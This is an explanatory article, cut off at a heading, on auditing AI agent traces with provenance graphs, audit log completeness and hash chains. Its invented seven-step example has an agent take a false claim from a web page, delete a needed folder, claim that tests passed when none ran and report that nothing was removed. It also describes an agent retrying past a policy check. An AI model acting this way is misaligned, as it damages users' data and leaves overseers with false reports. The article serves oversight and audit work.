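# Auditing AI agent traces that mix private reasoning with tool use

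## What an agent run contains and what an auditor asks of it

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools and read their results. The tools might fetch a web page, run a command, edit a file or query a database. Between calls, the model usually writes working notes in ordinary language, called reasoning text or chain of thought, which users may see only in summary or not at all. The harness, which is the conventional software around the model, assembles the model's input, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log.

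Auditing a run means working out from the surviving records what happened and why. A run may need an audit even when its result is correct. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or how memory shaped the decisions behind it.

A run's trace is all the records of that run, from whatever source. The transcript is the part of the trace that holds the messages, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a set of 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel.

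### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern by prompting a language model to alternate written thoughts with actions such as searching Wikipedia. In this setup, a thought changes nothing outside the model and only adds text that the model can use in later steps.

Current products use the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness first builds a list of items: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the user's request. It sends the list to OpenAI's server, which arranges it into the final prompt and controls the content of one more item, the system message. The model then writes reasoning text, followed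 by either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to print a file.

If the model has issued a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the reasoning, the call and the result to the list. An identifier ties the result to the call. The harness then sends the whole list to the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model ends the turn by writing a message without a tool call.

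A model's context is everything it receives as input at one step. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request as independent and stateless, so the model keeps nothing from the previous step unless the harness or the server supplies it again. At each step, the model can therefore use only its context and what it learned in training.

Current models reason between tool calls within a turn, as well as before the first one. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, treats a tool-use loop as a single turn, and reasoning between calls is automatic when the model decides how much to think. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes the same ability. In an example from Google's *Thought Signatures*, a user asks the model to check a flight and, if it is late, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model calls the flight tool, learns that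 the flight is delayed until noon, books the taxi for ten and reports back, in one turn of three steps.

How much reasoning surrounds an action depends on the settings. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares two versions of a run in which the user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and a comparison with the average month. With reasoning between calls, the model writes a note after the calculator returns 7,500 and another after the database returns 5,200. Without it, the model reasons once at the start, then queries the database after the calculator result without writing anything in between. Even when reasoning is on, a model may skip it for a simple request, so an action with no reasoning text before it doesn't prove that somebody lost or deleted a record.

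The loop also has a weak point at its end, because no step that Bolin describes checks the agent's final message against the files on disk. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, but that each turn always ends with a message, such as an announcement that the agent has added a file. The model writes that message the same way it writes everything else.

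### Why the context is not the log

Yao and colleagues defined the context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the full sequence of observations and actions up to that point, with the thoughts appended as they arise. Under that definition, a complete log up to step t is the same as the context, so anyone who has the log can read exactly what the model read. In present-day systems the two differ, mostly because a long run would overflow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one request.

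One remedy is to delete old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a scheme that developers can switch on, in which the server clears the oldest results once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent and replaces each of the others with a placeholder. This happens before the prompt reaches the model, while the developer's application keeps the full history. Suppose an agent read a web page at its fifth call and acted at its sixtieth. The page is still in the application's log, but the model may have had only a placeholder at the sixtieth call. An auditor can't tell from the messages alone that anything was cleared, but the server's response includes a count of the cleared results and tokens. Because clearing starts with the oldest results, an auditor who has those counts can work out roughly what was missing.

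Compaction goes further and replaces the history with a summary. In one version that Anthropic offers, the model writes the summary itself, reducing a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. The agent then has only this summary of its earlier steps, including any mistakes in it. Anthropic says the method is less suited to tasks that need precise recall of early details. OpenAI's compaction condenses earlier history into an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable", and developers may then drop the items that came before it. If a harness drops them and keeps no other copy, the auditor can read neither the original history nor its replacement.

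Reasoning text follows separate rules, which vary by model. Anthropic's older models lose the reasoning from earlier turns when the user sends a new message, while its newer ones keep it by default. OpenAI made the same change to its default with GPT-5.6. However, OpenAI says its service can leave a reasoning item out of the model's input even when the item stays in the request, so a logged request does not prove that the model received the reasoning in it. The server also removes reasoning items when a developer switches to another model family or a less capable model and, from GPT-6.2 on, when the developer edits earlier history. The response includes a diagnostic field that gives the reason for a removal, but an auditor can use it only if the harness saved it. From Gemini 3.5 Flash on, Google's models can draw on reasoning from all previous turns if the application sends back the encrypted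 signatures that represent it. Google tells developers they can clear those signatures to cut costs. Two runs with identical logged messages and tool calls can therefore differ in whether the model had its earlier reasoning to work from.

Systems also add material to an agent's context. An agent with a memory tool can write notes to files and read them back later. Anthropic's server warns the model when context is about to be cleared, so that the model can save what matters first. In an example from Anthropic's cookbook for developers, a research agent builds on its findings over several sessions, so a sentence in today's context may come from last week's run. Today's transcript will show the agent opening the memory file, but an auditor would need the earlier transcript, if it survives, to trace where the sentence came from and check whether it was ever true.

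### Four questions, and three senses of "knew"

An auditor reads these records to find out what the agent had seen, what it took to be true, what it did, and why.

To establish what the agent had seen at a given step, the auditor needs either the context at that step or the log plus a record of every deletion, summary and addition made to the context up to then. The agent's actions include its tool calls and their side effects, which are changes outside the model's context, such as a deleted file or a sent request. The harness can easily record tool calls because it has to handle them, but side effects appear in the transcript only if the tool returns some sign of them.

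What the agent took to be true, and why it acted, are harder, partly because the word "knew" is slippery. Someone who says that an agent knew a file was important may mean any of three things:

- Seen: the information was in the agent's context.
- Stated: the agent wrote the information down, in its reasoning text or in a message.
- Used: the agent's action depended on the information, so that it would have acted differently had the information been absent or different.

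What a model was shown, what it states and what it acts on can differ. It may overlook a warning deep inside a long tool result, state a fact that it recalled from training or made up, or act on a detail that it never mentions. Information can also influence an action without justifying it. Wang and colleagues therefore separate what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. Their example is a false memory item that causes an action but supports nothing.

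Yao and colleagues wrote optimistically that people could readily tell a model's internal knowledge from information it had fetched, and could inspect the reasoning to understand the basis of its actions. Their evidence included 200 question-answering runs that they labelled by hand. Among runs with correct answers, 6% of those with tools contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% of those with reasoning alone. They were checking whether the text was accurate, but only experiments that alter what the model reads or writes can test whether its actions depended on that text.

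Reading transcripts in bulk can explain agents' failures in broad terms. The AI Security Institute's 6,390 transcripts came from agents based on nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises. Pass rates gave the share of attempts that failed, and the transcripts helped to sort the failures by type. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, stating in around 30% of their messages that the task was unsolvable. Two called a tool in fewer than half of their turns despite an instruction to call one every turn. An evaluator who can see that an agent refused will not mistake the failure for a lack of skill, but identifying a refusal does not explain its cause.

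### An invented run in seven steps

A small invented case makes the differences concrete.

1. A user asks an agent to upgrade a library in a software project.
2. The agent calls a fetch tool to get the library's changelog, a web page listing the changes in each version.
3. The tool returns the page. It contains a false statement, that an old folder in the project is safe to delete. The project still needs files in that folder.
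4. The model writes reasoning text: the old folder is safe to delete, so the next thing to do is run the library's migration script.
5. The agent runs the script. The script deletes the folder and sends a network request to an outside server. The tool result has a line about the deletion and none about the request.
6. The model writes reasoning text to the effect that the tests passed. No tool call ran any tests, and no tool result mentions them.
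7. The agent reports to the user that the upgrade is complete and that nothing was removed.

With only the transcript, an auditor can properly answer just one of the four questions: what the agent had seen. The run is too short for the context to have been cleared or compacted, so the log matches the context if the harness added no memory and the provider's system message held nothing relevant. The agent had the false statement in its context from step 3 onward and the line about the deletion from step 5 onward. It never opened the script, so it had not seen the code that sends the request.

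The transcript shows only part of what the agent did. It contains both tool calls, and the output shows the deletion, which is enough to establish that the report in step 7 is false. The network request doesn't appear anywhere in the transcript. To find it, an auditor would need an outside record, such as a firewall log, and nothing in the transcript would prompt anyone to look for one.

On what the agent took to be true, the auditor has its statements, and these stand in different relations to what it had seen:

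| Information | Seen | Stated | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old folder is safe to delete (false) | Yes, step 3 | Yes, step 4 | Unknown |
| The script deleted the folder | Yes, step 5 | No; step 7 has the opposite | Unknown |
| The tests passed (no record of any tests) | No | Yes, step 6 | Unknown |
| The script sent a network request | No | No | No |

The "unknown" entries leave the last question, why the agent acted as it did, unanswered. Perhaps the false statement led the agent to run the script, or perhaps the agent would have run it anyway as a routine part of any upgrade, and the sentence about the folder in step 4 made no difference. The order of events fits both accounts, and the reasoning text that supports the first was written by the agent itself. To tell them apart, someone would have to rerun the model from step 3 with the false statement removed from the page. The report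 in step 7 is just as ambiguous. The model may have overlooked a line of output, written the sort of closing message that usually follows an upgrade, or concealed a deletion it had noticed, and the record would show the same seven steps in each case.

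## Provenance models: turning a run into a graph of sources and causes

The transcript of the seven-step run lists events in order, but most of an auditor's questions are about how those events connect. For example, an auditor may ask which page the agent was working from when it ran the script, which call produced the line about the deletion, and what the final report is based on. A provenance graph records these connections. Its nodes are the run's items and events, and each link between them has a type, such as "used" or "generated". Well before language models could call tools, scientists kept provenance records of their computations, and security analysts drew similar graphs to trace break-ins.

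### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides the standard vocabulary and defines three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as editing a file. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software, not only an AI agent.

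When one of an entity's "fixed aspects" changes, the result is a new entity. In W3C's example, driving a car from Boston to Cambridge uses one entity, the car in Boston, and generates another, the car in Cambridge. Similarly, a file before an edit and the file after it are two entities, so a graph can show which version a program read.

Five links do most of the work:

| Link | Meaning | Example from the seven-step run |
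|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The script run used the command that the model wrote |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | The fetch produced the text of the changelog |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used some unspecified thing that another generated | The model call at step 4 drew on the fetch |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity came from transforming, updating or building on another | The sentence about the folder in step 4 repeats the page |
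| wasAttributedTo | Someone or something bears responsibility for an entity | The final report comes from the AI agent |

W3C's definition of usage lets an auditor rule out causes, because an entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity started to use it. The model call that asked for the changelog came before the agent had the page, so the false statement on the page can't have influenced that call.

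It is harder to establish that something was a cause than to rule it out. An activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. Derivation requires both a chain of use and generation and some actual influence, but W3C leaves open how to establish that influence. The gap between use and derivation is small for a program that converts one file into another, but large for a language model, which may process a hundred pages of context to write one line.

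### Plans and records

W3C's provenance model also distinguishes plans from what happened. It treats a plan, the set of steps an agent intended, as an entity that the record can link to an activity. An auditor can then check whether the activity followed the plan.

In conventional scientific computing, programmers first write a plan of the tasks and their dependencies, and a workflow system then executes it. The record of the run doesn't need to include the reason task B ran after task A, because that reason is in the plan.

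Once a model chooses the path, a record that step B followed step A no longer explains why B ran instead of C. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) sorts workflows by how far a learned model controls them. The model may be one task at a fixed place in the plan, pick between alternatives that a programmer defined, or create and cancel tasks during the run. In the most tightly coupled systems, the results also retrain the model that chooses what to run next. Alnasir's list of what the record needs when a model picks the branch includes the model version, the exact input, the decision rule or threshold, the resulting branch and, where the output is probabilistic, a measure of confidence.

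An AI agent can't supply everything on that list. A model that ranks chemical compounds usually works with a cut-off that somebody wrote down. An agent that reads a changelog and then runs a script has no separate rule to record, and the nearest thing to a plan is the text it wrote along the way. The graph can include that text as a plan in W3C's sense, but the agent may not follow it. In step 4 of the invented run, the agent writes that it will run the script and then runs it. In step 6 it mentions tests, but the graph contains no matching activity.

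### Adding prompts and model calls

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the W3C provenance vocabulary to cover AI agents. Some agent software already logged prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the workflow, which made it hard to trace an agent's mistake to the results that depended on it.

Their model treats each tool execution and each language model call as an activity. A language model call uses a prompt and a particular model, recorded with its name, provider and settings. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent. A *wasInformedBy* link joins a tool execution to the model calls it relied on. The graph also records ordinary tasks and data, where each task ran, and how much computing power it took.

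Two additions to the code capture all this. A one-line marker called a decorator, placed above the function that implements a tool, records the function's inputs and outputs each time it runs. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response. Because ordinary software writes these records, they don't rely on the agent's account of itself. However, the wrapper runs on the developer's side and captures the prompt as sent. If the provider's server clears old tool results before the model reads the prompt, the graph will still contain the full version.

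The demonstration concerned a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer, and a scoring routine rates each option. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o then picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so a single error could spread through a print of thousands of layers. The live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that mimicked the printer's.

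They showed five kinds of query. A user can trace a decision back to the first sensor data, look up the options and the reasoning behind a choice, or retrieve the prompt and response that preceded a surprising decision. A user can also follow a decision forward into later layers, or find out where bad data came from and where it went. In one example, the user types the question into a chat window in ordinary language.

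The demonstration shows that one graph can hold the material for such queries. Souza and colleagues did not score the queries' answers against runs in which the true cause of an error was known, so the demonstration doesn't measure whether the answers are right. The query about bad data starts from a decision that someone has already found to be faulty. The query about reasoning returns the model's written account of its choice. Each prompt is a single node, so the graph shows that the model received the scores, the previous decision and the user's guidance together, but not which of them affected its response.

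### Influence and support

Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers 71 works, start from the same W3C base but distinguish more types of link. They first split up the log entries, because a log often keeps a tool call, its arguments and its result in one record. In their graph, the call is an event, the result is an item with content, and a link joins the two.

They define the graph of a run as G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of links. The function τ gives each node a type, λ gives each link a label, and α attaches details such as timestamps. Two nodes can have several links between them, so the graph can record separately that a page supplied the wording of a claim and that the page supports the claim.

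There are nine labels, in four families. What distinguishes the families is the kind of evidence that settles whether a link holds:

| Family | Links | How to tell whether a link holds |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Compare the two contents; for Invalidate, also check authority and timing |
| Content derivation | Derive | Ask whether one content is a copy, summary or other transformation of the other |
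| Causal dependence | Trigger, Depend-on | Remove or change the source and run the step again |
| Procedural dependence | Use, Generate, Update | Read what the harness logged |

Trigger concerns whether a step happened, while Depend-on concerns how it happened, such as which arguments were used in a tool call. Update means a new version of an item, such as an entry in the agent's memory, has replaced the old one in the same place. Invalidate marks an item as unusable from a certain time but leaves it in the graph, so an auditor can still see what the agent had relied on.

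Support is a relation between the content of a source and the content of a claim. A report that revenue was $2.1 billion supports the claim that revenue exceeded $2 billion, even if no agent ever read the report. Influence depends on what happened during the run, and it can exist without support. If an agent summarises a real passage wrongly, the passage influenced the agent's claim but doesn't support it.

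Judgments of support have their own weakness, because someone must decide how strongly evidence has to favour a claim to count as support. Wang and colleagues want annotators to set that threshold in advance. Without a stated threshold, two people who read the same transcript will draw different graphs.

Timestamps record order in time, which is not among the nine. One step coming just before another does not establish a dependence between them. Wang and colleagues also take a missing link between two steps to mean only that nobody has established one, so a link may still exist.

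### Recorded, inferred and self-reported links

Each link also has an origin. The harness writes recorded links as the run goes on. A person or a model judges inferred links afterwards. Self-reported links are those that the agent itself asserts, for instance by citing a source. (Wang and colleagues call the three origins instrumented, inferred and declared.)

Logs always record Use and Generate links. Depend-on links always have to be inferred, because no log contains what would have happened otherwise. Trigger links are usually inferred too, except where the harness itself starts a step in response to an event, such as an automatic retry after an error. Blaming a failure on a message between agents also requires inference, because a log can establish that the message was sent but not what would have happened without it.

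A Support link can be inferred or self-reported, and one pair of items can have both kinds. A citation error occurs when an agent cites a page that a checker finds doesn't back the claim. Wang and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for cases where the page backs the claim but the agent never cited it. A graph can represent these two cases only if it records whether each link was inferred or self-reported.

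The recorded part of a provenance graph may therefore be exact while the rest is guesswork, and a single accuracy figure for the whole graph would hide the difference. None of the systems that Wang and colleagues compared is reported to protect the records against later alteration, which is a separate problem from accuracy.

Reasoning text is easy to misplace in this scheme because the harness logs it along with everything else. In step 4, the model wrote that the folder was safe to delete, so the next thing to do was run the script. The log shows that the model wrote this, but the sentence isn't an observation of the computation that led to the command. Anyone who uses it to link the reasoning to the decision to run the script is relying on the agent's own account. Full access to hidden reasoning wouldn't change this, since a complete copy of the text would still be the agent's account.

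The text may also be a cause. Once the model has written the sentence, it becomes part of the input the model uses to write the command. The same sentence therefore appears in the graph both as an input to later steps, which is a recorded fact, and as a statement about causes, which is self-reported. Wang and colleagues accept self-reported links as evidence if the auditor labels them as such and checks them by replay or annotation.

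### The seven-step run as a graph

The invented run has three model calls and two tool executions. At step 2, a model call used the user's request and generated a fetch command. The fetch used that command and generated the page. At step 4, a model call used the request and the page, and generated the reasoning text and the command to run the script. The script run used that command and generated its output. The last model call, at step 6, used everything before it and generated both the sentence about the tests and the final report.

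The harness can record all of those links, but others have a weaker basis or are missing:

| Link | Origin |
|---|---|
| The model call at step 4 used the page | Recorded |
| The sentence about the folder derives from the page | Inferred, from the wording |
| The script run deleted the folder | Inferred, from a line in the output |
| The agent ran the script because of the false statement | Self-reported, in step 4 |
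| The script run sent a network request | Missing |

Suppose an auditor asks what led to the deletion. The search starts at the folder and moves back through the script run and the command to the model call at step 4. That call used the request, the page and the agent's general instructions. The page leads back through the fetch to the request. The search excludes steps 6 and 7 and identifies the model call that issued the command. It also finds a cause that isn't in the transcript, the script's code, which the agent never opened.

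Only the self-reported link connects the false statement to the decision, so neither the graph nor the transcript shows whether the statement affected the decision.

The page supports the sentence in step 4, because judging support means taking the source's content as given. When the auditor finds that the project still needs the files, that finding contradicts the page and invalidates the agent's claim. With those links added, the graph shows that the agent had a source for its claim and that the source was wrong.

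Now suppose the auditor asks what the false page affected. A forward search from the page reaches the model call at step 4, its reasoning text and its command, the script run, the output, the deletion, the last model call, the sentence about the tests and the final report. That is everything the graph records after step 3. The result is a cautious and useful list of things to recheck, but it is far too broad as an account of what the page affected, because it includes the sentence about the tests, which has no visible connection with the page. It also omits the network request, because the graph has no node for it.

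### Dependency explosion

Security researchers ran into the same problem with ordinary programs. To trace a break-in, an analyst can use the operating system's audit log, which records when each running program reads a file, opens a connection or starts another program. The log shows what went into a program and what came out, but not which input led to which output. A cautious analyst therefore has to treat every output as a possible result of every earlier input. For a web browser open all day, this creates too many links for the graph to be useful. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion, or dependence explosion.

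Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged an example in which a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails over 29 minutes. The user clicked a link in one of the emails to a malicious page, and a hidden program that gives attackers access ended up on the computer. Tracing back from that program through the audit log led to the browser, which had 225 connections, any of which could have been the source.

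Timing didn't show which connection the file came from. The connection closest to when the file arrived was to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the writing of the file. The browser handled several tabs at once and delayed writing files until it was idle, so neighbouring log entries were often unrelated.

Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy called BEEP, a system that splits a program's execution into units. Most long-running programs spend their time in a loop that waits for an event, such as a click or an incoming message, and then handles it. All 94 programs the team examined had this structure. BEEP finds the loops in the compiled program and logs where each pass begins and ends. It also logs cases where one pass leaves data in memory for another, because the graph would otherwise lose real connections.

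In the example, the number of links fell from 354 to 23, and the graph led straight to the malicious email. Across three staged attacks, BEEP's graphs were on average about 41 times smaller than those from the standard audit log, and programs ran less than 1.4% slower. BEEP learns from training runs which passes depend on each other, so it could miss a dependency that never occurred in those runs.

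An AI agent also runs in a loop, but treating each model call as a unit rules out hardly any possible causes. BEEP works because each pass of a program's loop usually deals with its own input, and only a few passes share data. An agent's harness, by contrast, sends the whole accumulated list back to the model at every step, so each call takes in nearly everything that came before it.

The number of possible links grows with the square of the run's length. In a run of n items, the second item has one possible cause, the third has two, and the last has n − 1, which gives n(n − 1)/2 possible links in total. A run of 200 items has 19,900, and one of 2,000 items has nearly two million. This count excludes joint causes, where two items may together produce an effect that neither would have produced alone. Clearing the context reduces the number of direct links, since an item that has left the context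 can't directly affect a later call. It may still affect one through a summary or note that the model wrote while the item was in context.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping agent records that can support later investigation, starts from the same observation. It treats every token in a shared context as a possible cause of every later action, and describes this as a worse problem than the one that led to systems like BEEP. It therefore divides the context by source. Each stretch of text that arrives from one source at one time becomes a unit, and software gives it a label on arrival that nobody can change later. The design then narrows down the possible links in three stages, starting with a comparison of wording and meaning.

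Such a comparison would work on part of the invented run. It would keep the link from the page to the sentence about the folder, because they share wording, and would probably drop the link to the sentence about the tests. But similarity is better evidence of derivation than of dependence. A standing instruction to finish quickly could lead an agent to skip its tests even if nothing the agent writes repeats the instruction's wording, and pruning by similarity could remove that link. The agent may also repeat a sentence from a page that has no effect on what it does next.

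### From a claim back to its evidence

Auditors often start with one sentence in the agent's final message and look for the evidence for it, so they don't always need the whole graph. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of review. The tool runs alongside a coding agent, copies the agent's transcript unchanged and builds a layered graph on top of it.

Conventional software creates the bottom layer by sorting the transcript into records, flagging any entries it doesn't recognise so that they aren't dropped unnoticed. A separate language model, the tracer, then groups the records into pieces of work and groups those into phases such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds several types of link, including those from a change to the test that checked it and from a claim to the evidence that supports it. A reviewer can start at a claim, follow the links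 back and open the original records at any point.

Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions with OpenAI's Codex. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Its first script failed because a software component was missing. The graph connected this failure to the repair, the successful second run, and the tables and plot behind the final report. In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests, but the agent then checked how similar functions treat missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. The finished code is a single function and the agent's closing message reports one passing run, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour.

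In the invented run, a graph like this could show that the statement that the tests passed was unsupported, because no test run would be linked to it. It wouldn't show the network request, because LEDGER identifies files and other objects from the text of commands and their output, and the request appears in neither.

The tracer infers every link above the bottom layer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They recommend using the graph as a guide to the records, not as a source of truth. The tracer can also read any summaries of the agent's reasoning in the transcript, so some inferred links may depend on a second model's judgment of the agent's own account. Two worked examples can show what a reviewer might find, but not how often the links are right or whether reviewers catch more errors with the graph. Kim and colleagues note that they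 have not tested whether building the graph of the same session several times gives the same result.

### Calls for explicit provenance

Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from sources through actions to conclusions. Other researchers have argued that agents should not do consequential work without explicit provenance, and support this with experiments on narrower questions.

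Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to make responsibility for harm something that one can calculate. They define the causal contribution of a party p, such as a model developer or the operator of a platform, to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here τ₋ₚ is the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. If the harm had a 90% chance of happening in the actual run and a 30% chance without the party's decisions, that party's contribution would be 0.6. Each party's responsibility is proportional to its contribution, provided it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remainder falls to institutions such as regulators and certifiers.

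Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor because nobody can observe it directly. They trained monitors to predict from the first part of a run whether it would fail, on four benchmarks that include web browsing and command-line work. The monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model not trained for the task. Such predictions are useful for stopping a run early, but a sign that predicts failure may not cause it. In the web-browsing runs, the strongest sign was an early return to the homepage, with an estimated failure risk of 0.857, but an agent may well return there because it is already lost.

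The same difficulty affects their worked example of assigning responsibility. They trace a poorly aimed search query (risk 0.510) to the developer of the agent's search skill, and a detour to an outside search engine (risk 0.434) to the platform's operator. They did not rerun the task without the query or the detour, although their own definition requires that comparison.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested whether an agent that does the right thing also gives the right grounds for it. A small language model received records from an invented company and had to choose an action and cite the records that authorised it. The model ran three times on each of five scenarios. It chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited records that had no authority over the matter, such as a research note. All six came from the two scenarios in which no record applied.

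Salas then added a step in which the model first judged which records applied, and software tied the later decision to that judgment. When this step ran only after the model had signalled a need for it, the wrong citations disappeared. When it ran every time, two of the 15 runs still had them. Salas points out that such software can faithfully preserve a wrong judgment. The experiment checked citations against a list of the records that applied, so it tested support. It didn't remove any record to see whether the action would change, so it can't establish which records the model acted on.

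A further experiment tested a rule for detecting when a set of documents lacked something a decision required. The rule had worked on cases Salas wrote. For this test, AI models produced 30 new sets independently of the rule. AI reviewers judged 23 of them incomplete and seven complete, but the rule blocked all 30.

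## Theory of audit logs: completeness and integrity

The graph of the seven-step run had no node for the network request because the log had no entry for it. Gaps and errors in a log carry over to any graph built from it, so an auditor needs to know how far to trust the log. Computer scientists have good methods for detecting changes to a log after it is written, but much weaker methods for checking whether it was complete and true to begin with.

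### Four properties

People who call a log reliable may have any of four properties in mind:

- Completeness: every event of a stated kind has an entry.
- Truth: each entry was true when the harness, or whatever else writes the log, wrote it.
- Integrity: nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since then.
- Reconstructable context: an auditor can rebuild exactly what the model received as input at each step.

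Each of these can fail in the seven-step run while the others hold:

| Property | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The script's network request has no entry |
| Truth | The harness fills in a status field, "tests: passed", from the agent's message |
| Integrity | After the user complains, someone removes the line about the deletion from the output logged at step 5 |
| Reconstructable context | The model received the whole changelog page, but the harness saved only the first half, and the false statement was in the second |

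Completeness depends on the kind of event. The log of the seven-step run is complete for tool calls because it records both, but it is incomplete for side effects.

Whether a log entry is true depends on its wording. If a model writes that the tests passed when they did not, the entry "The model wrote that the tests passed" is true, but the entry "The tests passed" is false. Similarly, an entry that reproduces a script's output is true if the script printed those words, even if the words are wrong.

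A log entry can also exist but contain too little detail to use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. The paper proposes two measures to distinguish missing entries from incomplete ones. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and record fidelity is the share of required fields that are preserved for each recorded action. If the harness had logged the command at step 5 without its output, coverage of tool calls would still be 100%, but the auditor would have lost the only sign of the deletion.

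Gaps in a log are hard to interpret because an event that nobody recorded looks the same as one that never happened. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the second attempt. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it without incident or retried to get around the policy. They suggest that the harness may need to explicitly mark the start and end of each phase, and regard the measurement problem as open.

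For the same reason, they give every policy check three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the policy, or the log has too little information to tell. Suppose a rule forbids the agent from contacting outside servers. The seven-step log has no field for network connections, so the correct result is the third. Software that searched the log for forbidden connections would find none and wrongly report compliance. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, no number of other entries can show whether the agent complied.

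### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. With a good hash function, changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. A hash chain applies the function to a log one entry at a time:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means concatenation. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. Each hash depends on every entry so far, so the last hash can represent the whole log.

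A toy log that can be worked by hand has three entries, the fetch, the script run with its output, and the final report, represented by the numbers 12, 45 and 30. In place of a real hash function, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number and keep the last two digits, starting from 0. Suppose someone later removes the line about the deletion, which changes the second entry's number from 45 to 46.

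| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Number after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Script run and output | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Final report | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |

An auditor who received the value 33 when the run ended can recompute the chain, get 40 and conclude that someone has altered the log. Removing the second entry would give 14. Someone could easily get around the toy rule by changing the last entry's number to 23, which would bring the final hash back to 33. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a compensating entry.

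The auditor's copy of the value 33 is essential. Anyone who controls the log and all its hashes can edit the second entry, recompute everything after it and present a consistent log that ends in 40. Removing the final report is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain that ends in 29.

Even with a safe copy of the final hash, the chain can't reveal the network request. The request was never logged, so 33 is the correct hash of an incomplete log. The chain wouldn't expose a false entry either. If the harness had wrongly recorded the status "tests: passed", the hash would still be correct for that text. The hashes are computed only from the entries, so they can show that two versions of the log differ, but not whether either version matches what happened.

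### Logs on a machine that an attacker may take over

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, written by Schneier and Kelsey in the late 1990s, deals with a computer that has to keep its own log, may later fall under an attacker's control, and is only occasionally in contact with a trusted machine. One example is an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank.

The trusted and untrusted machines start with a shared secret key, A₀. For each new entry, the untrusted machine extends a hash chain and computes a tag from the latest hash and the current key, which only someone with that key can do. It then replaces the key with its hash, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently deletes the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the current key and can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they can't forge tags for earlier entries. The trusted machine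 kept A₀, so it can regenerate every key and check every tag. A closing entry stops the attacker from cutting the log short and presenting it as finished.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker takes over a machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. Their method can detect deletion if the machine eventually contacts a trusted machine, but preventing deletion requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. An attack may also leave no entry, so nobody can be certain that the machine was uncompromised before a given time. An attacker might also add entries for a fake attack hours after the real one.

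These limits matter for agents whose commands run on the computer that holds the log, because the script at step 5 could be malicious. If the harness logged the command and switched to a new key before running it, the script couldn't change the earlier entries undetected. It could still falsify the entry for its own output and every later entry.

Schneier and Kelsey add that their method is unnecessary where a fast, reliable and secure connection to the trusted machine is always available, because the untrusted machine can send each entry there immediately. An agent that relies on a model over the internet has to be online at every step anyway, so its harness could often do this instead.

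### Merkle trees

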